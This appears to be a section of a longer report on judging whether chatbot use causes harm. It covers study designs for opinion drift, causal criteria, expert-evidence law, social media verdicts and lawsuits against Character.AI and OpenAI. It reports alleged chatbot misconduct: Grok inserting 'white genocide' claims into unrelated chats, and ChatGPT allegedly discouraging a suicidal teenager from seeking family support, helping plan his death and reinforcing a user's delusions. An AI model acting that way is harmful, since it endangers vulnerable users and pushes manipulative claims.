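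Long panels, in which the same people answer the same questions for years, can show whether a shift in beliefs keeps growing. Velez and colleagues' design is a good model because they measured opinions before exposure started and every week afterwards. But a panel that compares users with non-users will show little difference if both groups' beliefs shift in the same way.

A third design compares topics instead of people, so it can work even if everyone is exposed to chatbots. Yakura and colleagues made a similar comparison between words that ChatGPT favours and words it doesn't. Suppose that popular chatbots lean left on 20 topics and are balanced on 20 others. If public opinion moves left by 1.5 points on the first set and 0.3 points on the second, the estimated effect is the difference, 1.2 points.

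The main danger is reverse causation, because chatbots learn from human writing and may favour views that were already gaining ground. A sudden change in a chatbot's leaning would provide a better test. Velez and colleagues mention one from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. If a change like that lasted for months, researchers could check whether opinions about South Africa shifted more than opinions on other topics. Researchers could also create such changes themselves, and Qiu and colleagues suggest using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for randomly chosen volunteers while they use it as usual.

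### Telling drift from learning

Some belief shifts are improvements. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that conversations with AI made people less likely to believe conspiracy theories. A single tailored message had about 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation, which suggests that people responded more to the information than to any rapport with the chatbot.

On political questions, researchers need another standard for what counts as learning. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue in depth before giving their opinions. About 44 percent of the study's participants said talking to an AI had changed their views, and the changes were associated with those seen in the polls. This suggests that some of AI's influence resembles that of an informed discussion, which would count as learning if one accepts that such discussions improve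 opinions.

Another check is to have AI argue both sides. If people changed their minds only because they had learned the truth, arguments for the wrong side should have little effect. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, an assistant that favored social media and one that opposed it moved opinions by almost the same amount. Both may have offered fair points, but which way people moved depended on which assistant they got.

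People's sense of having learned something is a poor guide to whether what they were told is accurate. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the methods that made AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims also had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied. Researchers therefore have to fact-check the claims. That can show whether someone changed their mind because of false information, but it can't settle whether a change in values, such as greater support for the death penalty, is a harm.

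## Deciding whether AI use causes a harm at all

Depression is clearly a harm, though people may never agree on whether a change in someone's values is one. But every study of chatbots and depression so far has some weakness that could explain its result. Someone has to weigh these studies together and judge general causation, which here means whether chatbot use can cause depression at all. Scientists make such judgments when they advise governments. In US lawsuits, experts for each side make them, and a judge decides whether a jury may hear their testimony.

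### Bradford Hill's nine viewpoints

To decide whether an association is causal, epidemiologists often start from nine viewpoints that Austin Bradford Hill proposed in *The Environment and Disease* (1965). Hill's earlier work with Richard Doll had linked smoking to lung cancer. The table applies the nine viewpoints to the claim that heavy chatbot use worsens depression.

| Viewpoint | Question | Chatbots and depression, December 2026 |
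|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | Weak: daily AI users had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression in a survey of US adults |
| Consistency | Do studies in different places and groups agree? | Unmet: Chinese students who used AI more often had no more symptoms |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one outcome only? | Unmet: depression has many causes, and people blame chatbots for many harms |
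| Temporality | Does the exposure come first? | Not established |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Unclear: some heavier users feel worse, but they chose how much to use |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Met: late-night chats can cost sleep and replace time with friends |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what else researchers know about the illness? | Untestable today: four years is too short to read much into national trends |
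| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Unmet: two weeks without AI did not significantly change mood |
| Analogy | Have similar exposures had similar effects? | Partly met: Facebook's arrival at US colleges seems to have worsened mental health slightly |

Hill wrote that none of his nine considerations could prove causation and that none was indispensable, although a cause has to come before its effect. He did not mean them to be added up into a score.

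The claim does best on the criteria of plausibility and analogy, but these are also the easiest to satisfy. For example, it is just as plausible that a chatbot relieves depression by keeping a lonely person company. The claim does badly on temporality, which matters much more, because in the study of Chinese adolescents distress predicted dependence on AI and not the reverse.

Specificity is usually the least informative criterion, since one cause can have several effects, as smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease. But it may help here to check whether the association is specific to one kind of use. Perlis and colleagues found it only for personal use of AI. That would fit if confiding in a chatbot caused the harm, but also if unhappy people were more likely to confide in one.

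The claim is therefore a reasonable but unproven hypothesis. Few studies have followed users for even a year, so nobody has ruled it out either.

### Studies that would go wrong in different ways

Studies can agree with each other because they share a flaw. If depressed people turn to chatbots, survey after survey will show that chatbot users are more depressed, even if chatbots have no effect on depression. Triangulation deals with this by comparing studies whose likely errors have different causes. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, who set out the method for epidemiologists in 2016, also recommend working out which way each error would push the result.

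Suppose that chatbots have no effect on depression, and that each of three studies has a 20 percent chance of wrongly finding harm. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three find harm is

$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

or 0.8 percent. If they all have the same flaw, they go wrong together, and the chance is still 20 percent.

Now suppose that each study would detect a real harm 70 percent of the time, and that researchers initially put the chance that the harm is real at 25 percent. Three studies that all find the harm would raise this to about 93 percent if their weaknesses are unrelated, but only to about 54 percent, the same as a single study, if they are always right or wrong together.

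A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove a bias the studies share. Pooling twenty surveys with the same bias gives a precise estimate that is still wrong.

The evidence on chatbots and depression includes studies with different weaknesses. A survey can exaggerate harm because of reverse causation, where depression leads people to use chatbots more. Reverse causation can't affect the trial in which Zhao and colleagues paid people to stop using AI, but that trial may have been too short for a slow harm to fade, in which case its results would not show the harm.

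So far, the survey of US adults links chatbot use to depression, but the trial doesn't. Reverse causation, in which depression leads people to use chatbots, would explain the difference, and so would a harm that takes months to undo.

A long natural experiment, such as Character.AI's removal of open-ended chats for under-18s, could help separate these explanations. If teenagers' depression scores improved as a result, that evidence would support the survey's findings without having the survey's main weakness.

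### What judges ask of an expert

A lawsuit usually can't wait for such a study. Someone who sues because they believe a product caused their depression normally needs an expert to testify to general causation, meaning that the product can cause depression. The judge decides whether to admit that testimony, and if no expert on general causation is admitted, the case usually ends without a trial.

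In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to admit only scientifically valid expert testimony. A judge may consider whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, and how widely the field accepts it.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the requirements for expert testimony. Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen* explains that the committee responsible for the rule thought many courts had wrongly let juries decide whether an expert had enough evidence and had applied the method properly. A December 2023 amendment therefore made explicit that the side calling the expert must convince the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets every requirement. Each opinion must also stay within what the evidence and method can support.

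California's state courts decide whether to admit expert opinions under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a standard Judge Carolyn Kuhl sets out in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025). A judge excludes an expert's opinion if it is speculative, if it uses material that an expert could not reasonably rely on, or if that material does not support the expert's reasons. But the judge must not choose between competing experts.

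Kuhl discusses two appeals that had different outcomes. In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), an expert relied on a single trial to testify that a diabetes medicine could cause heart failure. The researchers who ran the trial had warned that the finding might be a false positive, and the expert admitted that it could have been due to chance. He had also ignored other human studies that found no link. The appeals court upheld the decision to exclude his testimony.

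In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), an expert linked a railway worker's lymphoma to diesel exhaust, although no study had reached that conclusion. He had calculated that the worker's level of exposure would cause between 2,864 and 3,875 extra cancers of all kinds per million people. The trial judge excluded his testimony, but the appeals court reversed. It held that an expert doesn't need a study that states the same conclusion, particularly when few studies have addressed the question.

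An expert who testified today that heavy chatbot use causes depression would probably fall between these two cases. The expert could draw on several studies, but would have to explain why the ones that found no harm don't deserve more weight.

### Whether a new exposure needs epidemiology

Brown, in *Aerotoxic Syndrome and the Future of Toxic Tort Law* (2026), argues that some federal courts set too high a standard for expert testimony. They admit an expert only if epidemiological studies support the claim, and sometimes only if those studies show that the risk at least doubles. Such studies are the evidence least likely to exist for a new exposure, so plaintiffs lose before the research is complete, which weakens the incentive to finish it.

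Brown's example is an illness that flight crews attribute to engine oil fumes in cabin air. Exposure is intermittent, aircraft have no instruments to detect the contaminants, and there are too few crew members for large studies. Brown would let experts combine whatever epidemiology exists with toxicology, biological mechanisms, reconstructions of exposure and observations of patients. Brown accepts that wrongly finding causation is also a real danger, since courts could endorse disputed science and partisan experts could exploit a flexible standard.

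The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has been stricter. In 2023 it ruled against several people who said they had fallen ill after helping clean up BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It upheld the exclusion of expert testimony that did not identify how much exposure could cause the illnesses. A similar requirement would be hard to meet for chatbots because researchers have not agreed on how to measure dose.

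Brown's argument applies only partly to AI. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and companies have exact records of what they typed, so large epidemiological studies are possible and courts can reasonably expect them eventually. But it would be unfair to hold the lack of a study against a plaintiff if only the defendant had the data for it. A rule requiring a doubling of risk would also exclude real but smaller effects, which may be the most likely kind with AI.

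### The rulings on social media

The closest precedent for chatbots is the litigation over whether Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat harm young people's mental health. Judge Carolyn Kuhl oversees the cases that young users and parents have brought in California's state courts. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees the federal cases, which include claims by school districts and states.

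In September 2025, Kuhl admitted 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 general causation experts. One of them, former Meta employee Arturo Béjar, may testify that features such as endless scrolling encourage excessive use, but not that social media causes mental illness. Kuhl excluded Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who treats young people who self-harm. Rubaek had neither studied the effects of social media features nor thoroughly reviewed the research, and Kuhl held that treating patients is not enough to support an opinion about general causation. A psychiatrist who had treated several people with AI-associated psychosis could face the same objection.

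The companies argued that many of the studies showed only correlations. The paediatrician Dimitri Christakis, for example, cited a survey in which frequent social media use was associated with a 35 percent higher risk of persistent sadness, and acknowledged that sadness might be causing the frequent use. Kuhl left this objection for cross-examination, because the experts had drawn on many studies with different designs. The psychologist Jean Twenge also cited randomised experiments, which strengthen the case more than another survey would. In those experiments, people who cut down on social media for at least two weeks became less lonely and depressed.

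The companies also objected that the experts had grouped different disorders and platforms together. They relied on a 2023 federal ruling about acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, in which a judge excluded all five experts who linked its use in pregnancy to autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), partly because they had analysed the two conditions together. Kuhl considered that case different because the plaintiffs before her alleged a wide range of emotional harm, not two separate diagnoses.

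In July 2026 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, reversed much of the acetaminophen ruling and reinstated three of the five experts. Lowenstein Sandler reports that the court held that a joint analysis of both conditions might fail to convince a jury but did not justify excluding the expert's testimony. The court upheld the exclusion of another expert because he had not properly weighed Hill's viewpoints against each other, according to Carlson Attorneys' *Second Circuit Reopens the Door for Tylenol Plaintiffs Seeking Answers*.

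Twenge had not explicitly weighed the nine viewpoints either, but Kuhl saw no need for it because Twenge had concluded that all nine supported causation. An expert on chatbots and depression could hardly conclude that today, and would have to explain why the viewpoints that support causation outweigh the others.

Kuhl's reasoning is weaker on separating the effects of a platform's design from those of its content. A federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs have to blame the design. The psychiatrist Kara Bagot could not name a study that had shown people the same content with different features. Kuhl reasoned that studies which disregard content tend to suggest that the design causes the harm. But a study that doesn't record what teenagers saw measures the combined effect of design and content, and it could find the same result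 even if content caused all the harm. Kuhl argues more convincingly that these experts need only show that design *can* cause harm, without ruling out harm from content as well.

### A correlation of −0.056

The scientific dispute over social media is partly about how large an effect has to be to matter. Orben and Przybylski (2019) found a correlation of −0.056 between adolescents' hours on social media and their well-being. They considered it too small to matter, while Twenge cited the same number as evidence of harm.

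Suppose that half of a group of teenagers are heavy users of social media, and half of the whole group have low well-being. A correlation of that size would mean that 52.8 percent of heavy users have low well-being, compared with 47.2 percent of light users. If social media caused the whole difference, it would account for 56 cases among every 1,000 heavy users, which is enough to matter. But the relative risk is only about 1.12 and its E-value about 1.5, so a fairly modest confounder could explain the difference, and the correlation is too weak to show that social media causes it.

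### Both sides' experts in federal court

In *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed a rural Kentucky school district's claim to go to trial. Under Kentucky law, the defendant companies' conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm. Circumstantial evidence can establish this if it indicates that the conduct was a probable cause, not just a possible one.

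An earlier ruling had limited the claims to certain design defects, including weak parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account, and had excluded claims about recommendation algorithms and endless feeds. The ruling makes causation harder to prove from existing research, because most studies compare heavy users with light users. The claims now require comparing a platform that has poor parental controls with the same platform with better ones.

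*Social Media Cos. Can't Nix Experts In Schools' Health Trial* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers also allowed six of the plaintiffs' experts to testify about disruption and costs at schools. In March 2026 she excluded three opinions from two of the companies' experts. Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026) describes this as barring testimony that social media isn't harmful for children. A claim that a product is harmless also needs evidence, and a study that finds no effect may not provide it.

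Defence lawyers say that she left too much to the jury. *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (Malinowski, Cianciola and Hutchinson, 2026) argues that she admitted much of the plaintiffs' testimony on general causation without requiring the experts to connect general research on social media to particular features and harms. It argues that the 2023 amendment was meant to correct this mistake. *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal* (Alexander, 2026) makes a similar complaint, that the acetaminophen decision focused on whether the experts' methods were generally accepted and not on whether the experts had applied them reliably.

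The criticism has some merit where the claims concern narrow defects that few studies have examined. It doesn't apply directly to Kuhl, who was applying California law. Courts also still exclude general causation experts, as the same federal district did in 2026 in lawsuits over heavy metals in baby food (Winston & Strawn, *A Recipe for Exclusion*, 2026).

Federal appeals courts may also disagree about the judge's role. A petition summarised in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp* (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether a weak factual basis is always a matter for the jury. According to the petition, the First and Fourth Circuits hold that it is, while five others, including the one that covers California, require the judge to find a sufficient basis first. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2026.

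### Why a court and a scientific body can differ

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, read the evidence on social media more cautiously than the plaintiffs' experts did. In a 2024 report, which the companies cited to Kuhl, the Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media "causes changes in adolescent health at the population level".

The question before Kuhl was different. A general causation expert has to show that a product can cause harm "in the general population or in some subset of the population". Suppose social media made 500 vulnerable teenagers depressed and prevented depression in 500 others. The total number of depressed teenagers would not change, so a scientific body would be right to report no change at the population level, and an expert would also be right to testify that social media can cause depression.

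The standard of proof differs as well. A scientific body can say that the evidence is inconclusive and wait for better studies, but a civil jury has to decide whether the claim is more likely true than not. The standard is lower still for a California judge deciding whether to admit an expert's testimony, who only has to find the expert's reasoning sound enough for a jury to consider. Kuhl's ruling was therefore not a finding that social media causes depression.

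The experts also had evidence that the National Academies may not have had, including the companies' internal documents and newer studies. The neuroscientist Eva Telzer, who had been more cautious in 2023, testified that research since then supported a causal link to depression. But in a 2025 paper, she and her co-authors called the associations between social media use and well-being "inconclusive". Kuhl pointed out that the paper had five authors and may not have covered the same research. She left the companies free to question Telzer about it at trial.

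The two sides do contradict each other on whether there is a scientific consensus that social media harms young people's mental health. Bagot and Christakis claimed that there now was one, but the National Academies' report is good evidence that there was none in 2024.

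## Proving that AI use harmed a particular person

If a court admits a plaintiff's expert on general causation, the plaintiff has only reached trial. She then has to prove specific causation by the same "more likely than not" standard, which courts usually treat as a probability above 50 percent.

### When the risk more than doubles

Some courts derive that probability from a relative risk. Let $R_1$ be the risk of an illness among exposed people and $R_0$ the risk the same people would have had without the exposure. Out of $N$ exposed people, $N R_1$ fall ill, and $N R_0$ would have fallen ill anyway. The exposure accounts for the rest. If we pick one of the ill people at random, the probability that the exposure caused the illness is

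$$\frac{N R_1 - N R_0}{N R_1} = \frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

| Relative risk | Extra cases for every 100 that would have occurred anyway | Probability that exposure caused a given case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5 | 5/105, or 4.8% |
| 1.5 | 50 | 50/150, or 33% |
| 2 | 100 | 100/200, or 50% |
| 3 | 200 | 200/300, or 67% |

A relative risk of exactly 2 isn't enough to prove that an exposure caused a particular person's disease. Laleng and Feeny (2022), in *Law and Epidemiological Evidence*, compare 1,000 exposed people, 50 of whom have a disease, with 1,000 unexposed people, 25 of whom do. An ill person in the exposed group is as likely to have got the disease from something else as from the exposure, so a plaintiff who must show that the exposure was the more likely cause would lose.

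By this test, someone who blamed a chatbot for their depression would lose on today's evidence. Perlis and colleagues found 30 percent higher odds of depression among daily AI users. Even if AI caused the whole difference, the probability that it caused a particular daily user's depression would be about 23 percent. Facebook's arrival at US colleges raised depression from about 25 to 27 students in 100, which gives a 7 percent probability that Facebook caused a particular student's depression.

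Courts disagree about whether to require a doubling of risk. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a collection on the lawyer Schachtman's website, lists rulings on both sides. In 1982 a federal judge used the test for people who had developed a nerve disorder after a swine flu vaccination. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit required a doubling in a case about birth defects and a morning-sickness drug, and the Texas Supreme Court took a similar position in 1997. Another state court held the same year that a doubling was relevant but not required. In England, a Court of Appeal judge endorsed the test in 2009, but in 2011 a Supreme Court judge wrote that courts should not follow that guidance. Laleng and Feeny report that a defendant was still relying on it in 2021.

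### Cases that come early

Höfler notes that courts also count an exposure as a cause if it made the illness happen earlier. The formula can miss such cases. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised this objection, and *Causality and Association* (2007) cites them for the point that missing these cases biases the relative risk in the defendant's favour.

Suppose that without chatbots, one more person in a group would develop psychosis each year, and that chatbot use brings every case forward by a year. The first year then has two cases, the one due that year and the one due the next. Every later year has one, as before. Over ten years the group has 11 cases instead of 10, so the relative risk is 1.1 and the formula gives 9 percent. But all 11 people fell ill sooner because of chatbot use, so the right answer is 100 percent.

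*ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), also on Schachtman's website, replies that epidemiologists can calculate the relative risk separately for different periods after the first exposure. That only partly helps. In this example the relative risk would be 2 in the first year and 1 in every later year, so the formula would still give zero for nine of the 11 people.

AI use may cause the early onset of a mental illness that would have developed anyway. The psychiatrist Karthik Sarma describes this as one of three relationships between heavy chatbot use and mental illness. A plaintiff who proved early onset would probably receive less money, because, as Green and colleagues explain, a defendant who only hastened a harm owes less than one who caused a harm that would never have occurred otherwise.

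### Benefits that hide harm

The formula can also understate the probability when an exposure helps some people and harms others. Suppose that 4 in 100 people would become depressed without chatbots and 6 in 100 do with them. The formula gives a 33 percent chance that chatbots caused any one case, on the assumption that the original four are among the six. But if chatbots prevented depression in two of those four and caused it in four other people, there would still be six cases, and chatbots would have caused four of them, or 67 percent.

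*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) shows that the formula gives only a lower limit on the probability that an exposure caused a person's outcome. In its invented trial, 30 percent of people recover from a headache with aspirin and 12 percent recover without it. If Ann took aspirin and recovered, the probability that the aspirin cured her is between 60 and 100 percent, and the trial data can't narrow that range. This range also assumes that Ann resembles the people in the trial and that there is no confounding.

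Even when the relative risk is below 2, it may therefore still be more likely than not that the exposure caused the plaintiff's harm. But she has the burden of proof, so she needs other evidence to show this.

### An average applied to an unusual person

A relative risk is an average over everyone in a study. Green and colleagues cite an example in which a relative risk of 1.5 combines a fivefold risk in 10 percent of people with a 1.1-fold risk in the rest. The formula gives a 33 percent probability that the exposure caused a person's harm when applied to the whole group, but 80 percent for someone in the vulnerable tenth and 9 percent for anyone else. A plaintiff who could show that she belonged to the vulnerable group should win, and most other plaintiffs should lose. Nobody can yet confidently identify such a group among chatbot users.

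Plaintiffs often have other risk factors, and the probability that the exposure caused the harm depends on how these factors combine with it. Suppose that heavy use of a product raises an ordinary teenager's risk of depression from 4 to 6 percent, and that a girl with a violent parent has a 30 percent risk without heavy use. If heavy use adds the same two points to her risk, the probability that it caused her depression is 2/32, or 6 percent. If it multiplies her risk by 1.5, her risk rises to 45 percent and the probability is 15/45, or 33 percent.

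It could be even higher if the two causes reinforce each other more strongly. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about tenfold and asbestos about fivefold, but Green and colleagues put the risk for people exposed to both at 50 to 60 times the normal level. Researchers have no comparable figure for violence at home combined with heavy use of an app.

### Ruling causes in and out

Experts usually argue specific causation using differential etiology. *Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, 2021) breaks the method into three steps. The expert confirms the diagnosis, "rules in" the suspected cause by showing that it can produce the illness, and then tries to "rule out" the other possible causes in this patient. Courts often call this differential diagnosis, but in medicine that term means working out which disease a patient has. Doctors often don't need to know what caused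 a disease to treat it.

Ruling out one cause makes the others more likely. Green and colleagues suppose that genes account for half of the cases of a disease that occur without the exposure. With a relative risk of 1.5, an exposed group has 50 extra cases for every 100 that would have occurred anyway. If a test shows that the plaintiff doesn't have the genetic form, the 50 genetic cases drop out of the comparison, leaving 50 cases due to the exposure and 50 due to other causes. Any relative risk above 1.5 would then make the exposure more likely than not to be the cause of the plaintiff's disease.

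Proving what harmed a particular person is seldom easy. Sanders and colleagues describe a woman, loosely based on a real plaintiff, who developed diabetes after years of taking the cholesterol drug Lipitor. She was at an age when the risk rises, and she had a high body-mass index, a diabetic parent and high blood pressure. No test could show whether Lipitor or one of these other risk factors was responsible. Sanders and colleagues complain that courts too often treat the method for identifying the cause of one person's illness as logical deduction, when it combines statistics with assumptions about how the causes interact.

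Ruling out the known causes of a disease does little to show what caused a particular case if most cases have no known cause. Green and colleagues give birth defects as an example. For depression and psychosis, the bigger difficulty is that several known causes are often present at once, as they were for the woman who developed delusions about her dead brother.

A harm can also have more than one cause. Dawid and colleagues describe a man with lung cancer who smoked for 20 years and lived beside a busy road. Smoking and living by the road may both have been necessary for his cancer, so looking for *the* cause is a mistake. The probabilities that each was *a* cause can add up to more than 100 percent.

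### What counts as a substantial factor

In California, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause.

A substantial factor is easier to prove than a sole cause, but proving it still requires asking what would have happened otherwise. The standard instruction includes an optional sentence under which conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Suppose a girl with a violent parent and a compulsive Instagram habit becomes depressed, but would have stayed well if either had been absent. Both are then substantial factors. If the violence alone would have made her just as ill, the Instagram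 habit is not a substantial factor under that sentence.

### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury applied the substantial factor test in the first social media injury case to reach a verdict. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., or Kaley, sued over Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

She testified that she had used YouTube from the age of six and was on social media "all day long" as a child. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), she said she withdrew from friends and family, ran to the school bathroom to check her "likes", and developed depression and a distorted view of her body while comparing herself with others and using beauty filters. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and showed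 the jury internal documents about attracting children.

The companies offered a different explanation, pointing to medical records that described emotional and physical abuse at home. Meta argued that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said that her use had declined as she got older, and that she had averaged about one minute a day on YouTube Shorts, its feed of short videos.

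Neither side's evidence settles what would have happened without the apps. Abuse is a strong rival explanation, but it could also have made her more susceptible to the apps. The lack of any mention of social media in her therapists' notes is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may never have asked about it. The figure for Shorts leaves out ordinary YouTube videos, and Shorts began only in 2020, years after she started using YouTube. On her side, she gave her account after years in which she had reason to look for an explanation. The internal documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted and knew, but they don't show what made her ill.

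The jury sided with her by ten votes to two, with nine needed. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. Those shares divide responsibility between the two companies, and don't mean that Meta caused 70 percent of her illness or that there was a 70 percent chance it had caused any of it.

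Because of Section 230, the jurors had to disregard the content she had seen and judge only the effect of the design, which researchers have rarely studied separately from content.

Judge Kuhl refused in June 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said that YouTube would also appeal, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta says that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That is true of teenagers in general, but Instagram could still have been one of several causes in the plaintiff's case.

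### Why the settlements decide nothing about causation

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Virginia's attorney general, speaking for one side in the lawsuit, said that Meta's design features had "wreaked havoc on youth mental health". The trial in Oakland had begun the week before, and the settlement ended it before the jury could decide anything.

Much of the states' case did not depend on proving that any child became ill, because a company can break consumer protection and privacy laws even if its product makes nobody ill. Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms* describes the trial as being about whether Meta had hidden or played down harm to minors. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that the states also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13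 without their parents' consent.

The $17 billion, about 8 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, doesn't show what Meta believed about causation either. A company that saw a one in five chance of losing $100 billion would have an expected loss of $20 billion, so paying $17 billion would make sense even if it was sure its product was harmless.

The deal could still produce evidence, because Meta agreed to a "hard cap" on teenagers' daily time on its apps. If researchers measure mood and sleep before and after the cap takes effect, they may learn more about causation than the trial would have shown.

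Settlements have kept other individual claims from juries. The next two teenagers chosen for test trials in Los Angeles settled or dropped their cases. Two more, S.J. and K.D.B., were due for a joint trial in the autumn, but Meta settled with both by 30 October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled the following Monday, during jury selection. One verdict is not enough to show how juries would usually decide such cases, and the companies and plaintiffs choose which cases to settle.

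### The chatbot suits

The first widely reported lawsuit against a chatbot company over a death was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that months of intense conversations with the service's characters contributed to his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide causation. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families.

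In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine blamed ChatGPT for his suicide that April. They allege that he began using it for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it within months, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

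In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use. Both sides rely on the same chat history.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that month in California. Four concerned people who died by suicide, and the other three came from plaintiffs who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. At the start of 2026, no jury had decided whether a chatbot had caused a user's death or illness.

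### What chat logs add

A chatbot user's lawyers can read dated chat logs, whereas an asbestos worker's lawyers have to reconstruct exposure from job records and memories that may be 30 years old. The logs may also show how the user's state of mind changed. If a man discusses recipes for six months, then a theory of physics, and then his mission to save the world, the logs show the order of events much more clearly than his later recollection would.

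Logs can also come close to showing how the harm happened. A jury can read a chatbot's reply to a frightened user and see whether the user acted on it, whereas nobody can watch a fibre turn a cell cancerous. A plaintiff who followed specific advice within minutes has stronger evidence than one who gradually became more withdrawn over two years of ordinary conversation. Courts sometimes accept individual evidence of this kind without epidemiology, although slow harms rarely leave evidence this clear. Green and colleagues cite a 1999 appeal in which a worker had no epidemiological studies, but his symptoms appeared soon after exposure, and tests that removed and restored the exposure supported his claim.

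A despairing conversation with a chatbot before a suicide is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the death. About 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have written to it about suicide first. The chatbot's replies are better evidence, especially if they gave dangerous help or discouraged the person from seeking support. Courts are unlikely to see the logs of users whom a chatbot persuaded to get help, because those users don't sue.

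Logs also leave out most of a person's life. A breakup, a change of medication or a fight with a parent may not appear in them, and they show how someone felt before the first message only if that person describes it.

### Earlier illness and the person's own act

Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI has pointed to, raise the chance that he would have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. But they could also have made him more sensitive to what it wrote. No one can use a study of average users or his chat log to tell these possibilities apart.

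Under the eggshell skull rule, a defendant can be legally liable for harming someone who was already ill, even if a healthier person would have come to no harm. The plaintiff still has to prove that the defendant made the illness worse, and can usually recover damages only for the worsening. With depression, that requires estimating how the illness would have developed without the chatbot.

Even if a person who died by suicide would have lived without the chatbot, the suicide can break the legal chain of causation because it was a deliberate act. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a person whose negligence causes a mental illness can be liable for a suicide if the illness produced an impulse the victim could not control. If the victim understood the act and could have stopped, the suicide counts as an independent cause. The court allowed broader liability for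 defendants who had meant to cause serious distress.

That distinction is hard to apply to chatbots. A chat log may show that someone planned their death carefully for weeks, which suggests self-control, but also that the chatbot encouraged the plan. If the company's software flagged the danger, plaintiffs can argue that the death was foreseeable. But the flag is only evidence of what the company could have known, and a jury would still have to decide whether stopping the conversation or calling for help would have saved the person.

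The causal chain is longer when the user harms someone else. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions about her. The estate has to connect the chatbot to his beliefs, and his beliefs to the killing. If a jury thought the first link was 70 percent likely, and the second 70 percent likely given the first, the whole chain would be only 49 percent likely.

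Lost skills and gradual changes of opinion fit this kind of lawsuit even less well. Negligence claims usually require an injury to body, mind or property, and a programmer who can no longer find bugs has no illness to diagnose. A voter whose views have shifted may prefer the new views and not want to return to the old ones.

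## Liability rules for harms that cannot be traced one person at a time

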